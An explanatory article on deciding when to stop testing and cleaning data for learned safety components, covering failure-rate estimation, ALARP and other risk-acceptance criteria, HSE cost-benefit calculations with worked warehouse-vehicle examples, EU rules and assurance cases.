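# When to stop testing and cleaning data for machine-learning safety components

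## The decision to stop work on a learned safety component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, such as the stop-sign recogniser in an automated car. Its developers cannot remove every error, so at some point they have to decide that they have tested and improved it enough. They could still run more tests, collect more training data, correct wrong labels, try another model architecture, or leave the component as it is and spend the money on a second sensor. Most of these options would probably make the system a little safer, but each costs money and the budget is finite. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which testing or data work ends.

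Stopping work too early puts people at risk. Judging by benchmark results from 2019, a state-of-the-art traffic-sign recogniser might misread one stop sign in 200. If a car relied on a single classification of each sign and passed ten stop signs a day, it would misread about one every twenty days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would misread about 50 a day.

Stopping too late wastes money and can also reduce safety, because people remain exposed to a risk that the finished work would have reduced. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that a quick reduction in risk can be safer over a given period than a larger one that takes years. Suppose an update available now would remove 30% of a machine's accident risk, a better one would remove 50% but needs three more years, and the company can afford only one of them. Over five years,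 the early update removes the equivalent of 1.5 years of present risk (5 × 0.30) and the late one removes 1.0 (2 × 0.50). The late update has removed more risk in total only after seven and a half years.

### Who decides and who checks

In Great Britain, whoever creates a risk is legally responsible for controlling it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, calls this person or organisation the dutyholder. The Health and Safety at Work Act sets out what dutyholders must achieve and lets them choose how, so the company decides when to stop work on the component and must then defend its decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the dutyholder to demonstrate that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure. ONR's inspectors judge that demonstration, considering only factors within the dutyholder's control. If a company has broken the law,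 an HSE inspector can give advice, demand improvements or prohibit the activity.

HSE's guidelines on how inspectors should judge such demonstrations date from 2001, with minor updates in 2003, and HSE was reviewing them by June 2025. It is also still developing its approach to regulating AI.

A second group inside the company should do the checking. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends a verification and validation team separate from the people who write the requirements and build the component. That team sets its own data requirements, and a separate group manages its data. This way, the people who want to finish the work don't produce the evidence used to decide whether they can. The report also suggests having several teams write requirements independently, since close agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are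 sound.

### Failures, operating scope and evidence

A safety-related failure is a wrong output of the learned component that can contribute to harm. For example, a driverless warehouse vehicle might use a learned component to detect the hand signal that a worker gives to grant it right of way. If the component misses a signal, the vehicle waits, but if it detects a signal that nobody gave, the vehicle may drive at the worker. Only the false detection is a safety-related failure here, so a team that tracks overall accuracy could improve it for months without reducing safety-related failures.

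The operating scope is the set of conditions for which the developers intend the component, for example motorways in daylight and good weather. Many engineers call it the operational domain or operational design domain. A failure rate has a definite meaning only for a given scope, and it depends on how often each condition in that scope occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the failure rate of a classifier as the probability that it misclassifies a random input:

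λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability density of x in actual use. For a safety argument, I(x) should be 1 only for safety-related failures.

Suppose the warehouse component fails on 0.1% of inputs in good light and on 2% in poor light. If 5% of inputs come in poor light, λ is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, or about one failure in 513 inputs. In a darker warehouse, where 30% of inputs come in poor light, λ is 0.0067, or about one failure in 149. A decision to stop work on the same component may therefore be right for one warehouse and wrong for the other.

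An assurance case is a structured, reviewable argument, with evidence and assumptions, that a system is safe enough. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the vehicle is acceptably safe in this warehouse, and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence such as a test result. Regulations require some British industries, including nuclear energy, to produce one, as Dong and colleagues note. The reasons for ending work on a learned component belong in the assurance case, where reviewers can challenge them.

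Much of the evidence depends on keeping three datasets apart. Developers fit the model to the training data and measure successive versions on the analysis data to see what to improve next. (Machine-learning practitioners usually call the analysis data validation data, but in safety engineering validation means checking that a system suits its purpose.) Developers do not see the test data during this work, and the team uses them only to find out whether the finished component meets its target.

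The separation matters because choosing the version that scores best makes its error rate look lower than it is. If 20 versions of a component each have a true error rate of 2%, each should make about 20 errors on an analysis set of 1,000 images, give or take four or five by chance. If their errors are independent, the version with the fewest will make only about 12. The team will pick that version and record an error rate of 1.2%, but on new data the rate will return to about 2%.

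Dong and colleagues draw a related distinction between debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, and assessment testing, which estimates how often the component will fail in use. Debug testing oversamples hard cases, so its failure count is not an estimate of λ. Teams often need several rounds of debugging, retraining and assessment. If a team uses the failures from one assessment to guide retraining, those test cases become analysis data, and the next assessment needs new ones.

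### Criteria for acceptable risk

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Haugen and Rausand list seven commonly used principles in *Risk Assessment*. Three of them (ALARP, MEM and GAMAB) recur in work on learned components, as does positive risk balance, a newer principle from automated driving.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". British law requires a dutyholder to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. British regulators use this test alongside a division of risk into three regions. Risks in the unacceptable region are too high to run outside exceptional circumstances. People will live with risks in the tolerable region for the sake of some benefit, provided that somebody controls them and keeps them under review. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major-accident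 hazards such as chemical plants, adds that these risks are tolerable only when they are ALARP. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are so low that the regulator will rarely try to reduce them further.

ONR states that the ALARP duty in British law applies at every level of risk, and that the regions in this scheme are its own policy for directing attention. Engineers sometimes mistakenly read the scheme as confining ALARP to the middle region. A team whose component already carries a very low risk still has to make a cheap and effective improvement if one exists.

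The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) criterion starts from the natural death rate of the population group in which that rate is lowest. A new system must not add significantly to this group's existing risk. The permitted failure rates are therefore very low, and a learned component may be unable to reach them.

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") is the principle that a new technical system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. French law requires this for railways. The principle is hard to apply to many learned components because developers often use machine learning for functions that no earlier technical system could perform.

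Positive risk balance widens the comparison to the existing arrangement of people and machines. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do. Suppose that in one of every 5,000 encounters, a forklift operator wrongly believes that a worker has given way. No earlier machine reads such signals, so GAMAB gives no figure for an acceptable error rate, but under positive risk balance the operators' rate is a starting point. The words "on average" allow a system that does better overall but worse in some situations.

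It is still an open question how much better than people the system should be. Dong and colleagues call average human performance a promising reference for many systems with learned components, but the targets they cite for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer. A team aiming for the upper end needs much more testing than one aiming for the lower end.

MEM, GAMAB and positive risk balance can each provide a quantitative safety target before testing, meaning a maximum probability or rate of safety-related failure. ALARP provides no fixed figure, because what is reasonably practicable changes with technology and cost. The stop-sign recogniser that errs once in 200 signs might be as good as anyone could reasonably make it and still be far too dangerous to use in a self-driving car. This is a reason for an assurance case to argue separately that a component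 meets a fixed target and that its risk is ALARP.

### Why conventional software is easier to finish

Developers can check conventional software line by line against a written functional specification. For a learned component, the training examples take the place of that document. The National Academies point out that these examples are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. Because the examples are only a sample of what the component must handle, a team can never confirm that it has met every requirement.

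Machine-learning researchers usually take a dataset as given and look for the model with the lowest average error on it, whereas safety engineers, according to the National Academies, must first specify what data to collect and how good the data have to be. Low average error is also a poor guide to safety, because a training method can lower it by giving up accuracy in rare situations to gain some in common ones. Safety engineers want a verified error rate for each scenario, and a lower one where the harm would be worse. Much of the research community evaluates only the model's accuracy on its task. The National Academies found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice to draw on for the behaviour of the whole system in service.

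Learned components still fail sometimes after any amount of work. Distant objects, fog and darkness make the camera signal ambiguous. Training data have gaps and wrong labels. Models also pick up accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Conventional programs contain faults too, but a developer who finds one can usually trace it to particular lines and correct them. Mathematical proof offers little help so far. In 2025 the National Academies judged that the neural networks used for perception were orders of magnitude too large for current verification methods. Teams therefore have to rely on testing, which can bound a failure rate but cannot show that it is zero.

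The list of possible measures has no end either. Machine learning changes quickly, so a team that has tried everything reasonable may find a better architecture available a few months later. The world changes too, and a road vehicle will encounter kinds of vehicle that did not exist when its training data was collected. The National Academies therefore call for an outer loop in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain for as long as the system is in service. A team can end one round of work and still follow this loop, but it cannot wait for the loop to finish before releasing anything.

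More effort also usually brings some improvement, so it is hard to justify stopping at any particular point. Learning curves, which plot a component's accuracy against the amount of training data, often follow scaling laws. Suppose a component's error rate halves each time its training data quadruples, and each labelled image costs €1.

| Training images | Error rate | Cost of this step | Cost per percentage point removed |
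|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | – | – |
| 40,000 | 1% | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| 160,000 | 0.5% | €120,000 | €240,000 |
| 640,000 | 0.25% | €480,000 | €1,920,000 |

The error curve never goes flat, but each percentage point costs eight times as much to remove as it did at the previous step. The National Academies treat choosing an accuracy target on such a curve as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. At the last step in the table, spending the €480,000 on better brakes might improve safety more.

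More data will not fix some errors. Engineers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the measurements or labels and from things the sensors do not register. Another 100,000 images can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatoric uncertainty may require a better camera or more careful labelling. Some will remain even then, because no camera on the vehicle can see around a corner.

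### Three grounds for stopping

A team can defend a decision to stop by showing that the component meets its safety target. This requires a quantitative target, unused test data that represent the operating scope, and a confidence level, which is the required certainty that the true failure rate is below the target. The team can also stop at saturation, when further effort of one kind brings little measurable improvement. Engineers look for saturation on the analysis data. Or the team can argue that further work would cost too much for what it would achieve. This ALARP argument requires estimates of both the cost of the extra work and the harm it would prevent.

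These grounds can support different decisions. Suppose the stop-sign recogniser has a target of one error in 10,000 signs and has stayed at one in 200 through the last three rounds of data collection. Saturation is a good reason to end this kind of data collection, but the component misses its target by a factor of 50 and the team has no case for release. It has to change the architecture, add a sensor, narrow the operating scope or give up the application. Now suppose the recogniser meets the target comfortably, and a week of relabelling would halve its remaining errors. The test evidence is complete, but under ALARP the team still has to do the relabelling unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.

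## What "reasonably practicable" requires and how it is calculated

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the amount of risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner may omit the precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

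Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", so a company does not have to do everything it could. But the test favours safety, and a company must still take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth. The company must also prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places the same burden on the accused in criminal trials. A team that does not know whether another round of retraining would help therefore cannot assume that it would not.

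The 1974 Act refers to reducing risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lawyers shorten to SFAIRP. HSE applies the same tests to SFAIRP and ALARP, but court documents must use the term in the relevant statute.

### Good practice comes first

Most decisions don't involve a calculation. HSE's inspectors usually compare what a company does with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator accepts as reducing a particular risk to ALARP. A company that adopts good practice does not have to weigh the risks and costs again, because the people who established the practice have already done so, but its legal duty is unchanged.

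According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a company cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to argue against relevant good practice unless the alternative measure is unequivocally at least as effective. Suppose good practice for driverless warehouse vehicles is to fit a bumper that stops the vehicle on contact. The manufacturer cannot leave the bumper off just because it calculates that the hand-signal recogniser makes the bumper poor value for money.

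ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (current issue October 2025) ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, then standards and other written sources, and finally an industry's unwritten customs. Good practice means practice good enough to meet the legal duty, which does not require best practice. The concept is regulatory and has no basis in statute, so a company may use another method if it reduces the risk to ALARP. HSE warns that even a universal practice may fall short, and that new technology can raise the standard.

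There is little established practice for learned components, and in novel situations ONR regards good practice as only the starting point for a more detailed demonstration. The company then has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why doing it would be grossly disproportionate. ONR treats this mainly as a matter of reasoned argument. A cost-benefit calculation can support the argument, but neither regulator accepts one on its own. The company also cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk, a breach of another statutory duty or plainly poor engineering.

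### What counts as a cost

The company may count the costs of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, of training people to use it, and of any production lost as a direct result. For a learned component, these would include annotators' wages, computing time, engineers' time, test drives and the hours vehicles stand idle during the update. HSE expects companies to keep such interruptions short. If the vehicles come in for monthly maintenance, the team can install the update then and will have little idle time to count.

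A team can count only the costs that are necessary and sufficient for the measure. If it buys a labelling platform for ten products, it cannot charge the whole price to one safety improvement. The HSE checklist also excludes "gold plating" and costs that fall on other people, and it deducts savings from the cost. If retraining would also prevent £50,000 of damage to vehicles and shelving, a £400,000 programme counts as £350,000.

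A company's ability to pay does not affect what is reasonably practicable. HSE says it must give companies a level playing field, so it does not consider their size or finances, or the financial viability of the project. A start-up with six months of cash has the same duty as a large manufacturer. ONR takes the same view, but accepts that difficulty prioritising work or finding the means to do it can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble".

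The size of the fleet still matters, because the cost of retraining is mostly fixed while the harm it prevents grows with the number of vehicles. A company with 100 vehicles may therefore be entitled to refuse a programme that a company with 1,000 identical vehicles must carry out, regardless of what either company can afford.

### From harm averted to a spending limit

The calculation compares the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it would prevent. If only deaths are counted, the company may refuse the measure when

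C / ((r₀ − r₁) × T × V) > D

Here C is the cost of the measure, r₀ is the expected number of deaths a year without it, r₁ is the expected number with it, and T is how many years the benefit lasts. V is the value of preventing a fatality, a standard sum officials use for averting one death. D is the disproportion factor, which is how many times larger than the benefit the cost must be before the disproportion is gross. If D is 1, the formula is an ordinary cost-benefit test.

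HSE's checklist uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283, of which the deaths account for £6,684. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000. The sum is small relative to the harm because an explosion is so unlikely.

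The 2003 value in that example was £1,336,800 per death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now gives £2,264,000 per fatal injury, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is the financial cost, such as lost output, health care and legal expenses. Employers bear £111,200 of the total, so a company that counted only its own losses would value a death at about a twentieth of the official figure.

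HSE intends these values for most cost-benefit analyses of health and safety measures, but says they are considerably uncertain and recommends testing how much the result changes when they vary. In the same table, HSE values an injury at £45,600 if it keeps a worker away for seven days or more and £1,300 if the absence is shorter. A complete calculation adds the value of these injuries to the value of the deaths.

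When costs and benefits arise in different years, analysts discount them, giving less weight to later sums. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs and an effective rate of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The benefit rate is lower because people value safety more as they grow richer, and HSE assumed that this value would grow by about 2% a year. Discounting both at 3.5% would make a measure with distant benefits look worse than it does under HSE's rates.

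### How large the disproportion must be

No court has said what ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula either, and judges each case on its circumstances. Its published rules of thumb go back to its evidence at the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high. ONR still repeats these figures and attributes them to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE.

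The factor rises with the risk because of the Edwards judgment, in which Lord Justice Tucker held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE takes this to mean that the bias towards safety should grow with the risk, though it acknowledges that no authoritative case law settles the point. It adds that a larger factor helps to compensate for imprecise estimates. HSE also believes the judgement about disproportion should account for the possibility of many deaths at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

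None of this reasoning explains why the factor for workers should be 3 rather than 2 or 5. The numbers are conventions, and the company must justify the one it uses. In the chemical plant example, HSE puts the burden on the company to defend a factor below 10.

The requirement of gross disproportion is disputed. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to Nail (2025) in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, argued for a different test in a submission to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which adopted substantially the same wording. Under this test, companies would have to do what is proportionate in light of several aspects of the risk, and the disproportion would not need to be gross. The Taskforce also argued, in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), that government,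 not individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk.

The government responded more narrowly in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), committing to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. It argued that the industry had become too cautious, citing a target of 0.02 millisieverts for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The trade union Prospect warned in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that ALARP applies across industries, so a change could have effects beyond nuclear power.

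Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. A company outside the nuclear industry should still plan for the gross disproportion test in HSE's guidance.

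### A worked example: retraining for a fleet

In an illustrative example, a company expects its fleet of driverless warehouse vehicles to cause 0.020 deaths a year, or one every fifty years. A £400,000 retraining programme would reduce this to 0.012 deaths a year for ten years.

The programme would avert (0.020 − 0.012) × 10 = 0.08 deaths. At £2,264,000 per death averted, the benefit is £181,120, and the cost is 2.2 times that. The programme would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a factor of 3, the company could refuse the programme only if it cost more than £543,360, so the company has to go ahead.

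The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Deaths averted | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at a factor of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | £181,120 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Each death valued at £2.4m | 0.080 | £192,000 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Each death valued at HSE's 2003 figure | 0.080 | £106,944 | 3.7 | No |
| 20 longer injuries also averted per death | 0.080 | £254,080 | 1.6 | Yes |
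| Programme costs £600,000 | 0.080 | £181,120 | 3.3 | No |
| Deaths fall only to 0.016 a year | 0.040 | £90,560 | 4.4 | No |
| Deaths fall to 0.004 a year | 0.160 | £362,240 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Benefit lasts three years | 0.024 | £54,336 | 7.4 | No |

HSE's checklist still gives the 2003 value of a death, and a team that used it would wrongly conclude that it could refuse the work. The team could easily avoid this mistake by using the current value, which is public. Discounting matters less here. If the company pays the whole cost now and the benefits arrive at the end of each year, a 1.5% discount rate reduces the benefits to about £167,000 and raises the ratio to 2.4.

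The reduction in deaths is much harder to estimate, and it can determine the answer. At a factor of 3, the programme is compulsory only if it averts at least 0.0059 deaths a year, about three-quarters of the estimated 0.008. To know whether retraining is compulsory, the team would need to predict its effect quite accurately beforehand.

The duration of the benefit needs equal care, because a learned component often has a much shorter life than the vehicle, which may last ten years. If the company already plans to replace the model in three years with one that would be just as safe, the present programme lowers risk for only three years. To rely on this argument, the company would need a firm plan rather than a vague hope of a better model, and it would have to explain why people should bear the higher risk in the meantime.

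The choice of factor also changes the result. At a ratio of 2.2, the programme is compulsory under the factor of 3 for workers but apparently not under the factor of 2 for members of the public at low risk. It would be odd to protect warehouse staff better than visitors for this reason, and a company responsible for both groups should consider their risks together.

Estimates of the inputs often vary by a factor of three or more. Under the HSE checklist, if the company has not used the cautious end of the range, its case for refusal is not compelling when the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty. In the fleet example, the ratio of 2.2 exceeds the disproportion factor of 2 by only 10%. If the true benefit could be three times the estimate, the company would need a ratio above 6 to make a compelling case for refusal.

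Companies must also compare the available options with one another. HSE assesses each option against the present situation and requires the option or combination with the lowest remaining risk whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose a second sensor would cost £600,000 and reduce deaths to 0.010 a year. It would avert 0.10 deaths, worth £226,400, so its cost would be 2.65 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must choose the sensor over the cheaper retraining.

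If the company retrained first and considered the sensor a year later, the sensor would reduce deaths only from 0.012 to 0.010 a year. Over ten years, that reduction is worth £45,280, less than a thirteenth of the sensor's price. The order in which a team examines its options can therefore determine whether it has to buy the safest one, so the team should list them all before it starts spending.

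### Rules that give cost less room or none

The 1974 Act covers British workplaces generally, including the railway. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) regulates the railway's safety and economics. In 2024 it began a review, described in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, of how companies estimate costs and benefits and whether they systematically test what is reasonably practicable. ORR reported in a letter of March 2026 that the industry had strengthened its methods, with new guidance and better analytical tools. The industry has its own value of preventing a fatality, and the *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* for 2025–26 from RSSB, the British rail safety body, report that RSSB has updated it. A team working on trains should use that value or explain why it has not.

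Defence policy combines ALARP with a separate limit on risk. *Journey to ALARP* (2019), a set of Ministry of Defence training slides, quotes the rule that equipment's safety risks must be formally assessed, justified and declared both tolerable and ALARP. Cost can therefore justify omitting a further safety measure only if the remaining risk is tolerable.

European product law often does not mention cost. The table compares the British duty with the main EU texts and two international standards for road vehicles.

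| Text | How far risk must fall | May the cost of a measure count? |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | So far as is reasonably practicable | Yes, once it is grossly disproportionate |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation, Annex I | "As far as possible" without worsening the benefit-risk ratio | The text gives it no role |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | As far as technically feasible through design, with an acceptable remaining risk | The text does not mention it |
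| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | The text does not mention it |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III | As far as possible, given the state of the art | Indirectly |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No unreasonable risk | Yes, if the developer's acceptance criterion allows it |

The Medical Devices Regulation, which applies in full today, requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the ratio of benefit to risk. For example, a learned component that looks for tumours on scans would catch more of them if it were more sensitive, but at some point the additional false alarms would lead to so many needless biopsies that patients would be worse off. The manufacturer may stop at that point. Under this wording, the £4 million cost of another year of training is not a reason to stop. However, the Regulation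 also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which gives manufacturers some protection against demands for what nobody yet knows how to do.

Articles 9 and 10 of the AI Act set the rules for risk management and data in high-risk AI systems. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, so a provider might argue that cost affects what is reasonable. But the requirement to go as far as is technically feasible suggests that it does not. Article 10 is similarly unclear about how far a provider must correct its data. A provider could nearly always pay for one more check of its labels, and "to the best extent possible" does not specify when it can stop.

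The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Articles 9 and 10 will not apply directly to cars, which the AI Act leaves to vehicle-approval law.

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or reduce risks as far as possible through design, then add protective measures, and finally warn users of the remaining risks. Where the state of the art makes a safety objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. The preamble to the current Directive says its requirements should be applied with discernment, taking account of technical and economic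 needs. The European Commission's guide to the Directive accordingly describes the state of the art as the most effective means available at a reasonable cost. Cost therefore helps determine what counts as the state of the art, with no factor of 2 or 3 applied.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but is not good enough, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Both aim at the absence of unreasonable risk, which vehicle engineers define by reference to society's moral standards. ISO 21448 lets developers base their acceptance criteria on several principles, including ALARP, GAMAB and positive risk balance. Developers may take cost into account if they choose ALARP and can defend that choice. A regulator or court may use these standards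 as evidence of good practice, but unlike the EU texts, the standards are not laws.

A rule that excludes cost is especially hard to apply to a learned component because further work nearly always improves it a little. Read literally, "as far as possible" would require the company in the fleet example to retrain whether the programme cost £400,000 or £40 million, and then to retrain again for every smaller improvement. In practice, a manufacturer has to stop on some other ground, such as the state of the art or evidence that a further change would do harm elsewhere. A team selling the same vehicle in Britain and the EU should keep its cost argument separate so that the rest of its assurance case still holds where cost may not count.

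### Objections to the calculation

Many people object to putting a price on a human life, and officials usually answer that the figure is a price for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £22.64 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2,264,000 for a change that should prevent one death. A company that refuses to name a value still uses one when it decides what to spend on safety. If it rejects the £400,000 programme, which would avert 0.08 deaths, its decision implies that preventing a death is worth less than £5 million.

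The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that explicit, evidence-based values make decisions more consistent. They can justify more protection where officials now spend too little, and less where the benefits do not justify the cost. This is a good argument for stating a value, but a weaker one for using the same value everywhere. Maguire (2008) criticised safety engineers for almost blindly borrowing the Department for Transport's figure for road deaths, and even HSE's 2003 table doubled its value for deaths from cancer. The disproportion factor also raises the amount a company may have to spend. At today's value of about £2.3 million, a factor of 3 requires spending up to about £6.8 million per death averted, and a factor of 10 requires up to £22.6 million. British law therefore does not treat £2.3 million as a spending limit, which weakens the objection that it is too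 little for a life.

A more serious problem for learned components is that the team may not know how much a measure would reduce the risk. The 0.020 deaths a year in the fleet example might come from a chain of estimates like this:

20,000,000 encounters a year × 1/100,000 false detections × 1/100 collisions × 1/100 deaths = 0.020

The third term is the chance that a false detection leads to a collision, and the fourth is the chance that a collision kills someone. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of sixteen. Retraining would have to reduce false detections from 10 per million encounters to 6 per million. Even a test of one million encounters might not show whether retraining had worked, because chance alone could easily produce 6 errors from the old version or 10 from the new one.

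HSE advises varying the uncertain inputs and using cautious values. For the fleet, the company would calculate the ratio with both the best estimate of the benefit and the largest plausible one. If the cost is grossly disproportionate even to the largest plausible benefit, the company has a robust reason to refuse. The team can also spend a small part of the budget on a pilot, such as retraining on a tenth of the new data and measuring the change on the analysis data. If the team can't estimate even a rough range, the company has to rely on the qualitative argument that both regulators put first.

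These answers work best for expensive measures with small benefits. They do not help much when a measure's possible effect ranges from nothing to halving deaths, as it may for a new architecture or a large collection of rare cases. Because the company bears the burden of proof, not knowing how much a measure would help makes it harder to justify refusing it. This protects the public from a company that has not tried to find out, but it can also oblige a careful company to pay for one speculative improvement after another, with no grounds in the calculation for stopping.

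Catastrophic outcomes create a different difficulty, because the calculation requires a figure for how bad the accident could be. The worst explosion in HSE's example has a defined toll, and a warehouse collision can kill only the few people nearby, but debates about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) include scenarios ranging from a serious cyberattack to human extinction. At HSE's current value, a safeguard that removes a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophe is worth £2,264 a year if the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, and £2.264 billion a year if it would kill a billion. Whether the disproportion factor is 2 or 10 hardly matters compared with that millionfold difference.

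One reply is to apply the largest factor and the most cautious estimates. With no agreed upper limit on the harm, however, this can justify almost any expense, even on safeguards that are very unlikely to work. Another reply is to set a limit on the risk first and use ALARP only below it, in line with HSE's rule that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. Limiting the probability of a catastrophe does not require putting a price on the catastrophe, but somebody still has to estimate the probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), consider such estimates too unreliable to decide on directly. They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set limits on dangerous capabilities, and rely mainly on those limits when making decisions. Developers can at least partly test for a capability, which they cannot do for a one-in-a-million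 chance of disaster.

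## Arguing a fixed safety target and ALARP separately

A fixed limit on risk and a duty to keep reducing it require different evidence. In 2021, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, proposed splitting the assurance case for a learned component into two claims near the top. One claim is that the component meets a quantitative safety target at a stated confidence level. The other is that its developers have made the risk from its failures as low as reasonably practicable. The developers argue each claim independently, and the component is sufficiently safe only if both hold.

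The example is a mobile robot that moves goods around a factory. Existing driverless transport vehicles do not rely on machine learning for safety, and their limited ability to interpret their surroundings restricts where companies can use them. A forklift operator adjusts speed and distance according to a person's walking speed and direction, and whether the person makes eye contact or waves the forklift through. To come close to that performance, the robot needs a learned component that detects when a person has noticed it and is giving way. As with the warehouse vehicle, the dangerous failure is a false detection.

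The target for this component is at most one false detection of a signal in N cases within its operating scope. The researchers would choose N by positive risk balance, so that the robot drives at least as safely as a forklift operator, but they leave the derivation to each application. A year later, four of them co-wrote *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the target for the whole safety function and derives the component's target with established methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces how failures combine into a hazard. For example, if the robot's collision avoidance may fail once in 50,000 encounters, and a separate laser scanner stops the robot in nine out of ten false detections, the component may make one false detection in 5,000.

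The 2021 proposal uses a confidence level of 99.99% as an example. At that level, a component that misses its target has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test.

### Why neither claim is enough alone

The researchers illustrate the need for a fixed target with the recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200. Its developer might have had a sound ALARP argument, but a self-driving car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way to other people.

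Other learned components have the same problem. Adler and Klaes (2022; Klaes is also spelled Kläs), two of the five researchers, report in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one input in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The strictest level in IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Even if only one misclassification in five were dangerous, the best of these models would fail twice as often as that level allows.

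A team can also meet a target without having done enough. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning against operator errors whose risk is so low that people have always accepted it. The target can be lenient because even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none. Suppose workers disable the guard on a robot arm 400 times a year across a company's factories, and a new camera system has to warn them at least half the time. It misses 40% of cases, or 160 a year, so it meets the target. If a week of relabelling would cut the misses to 20%, workers would get 80 more warnings a year. Only ALARP gives the company a reason to do that work, since the system already meets the target.

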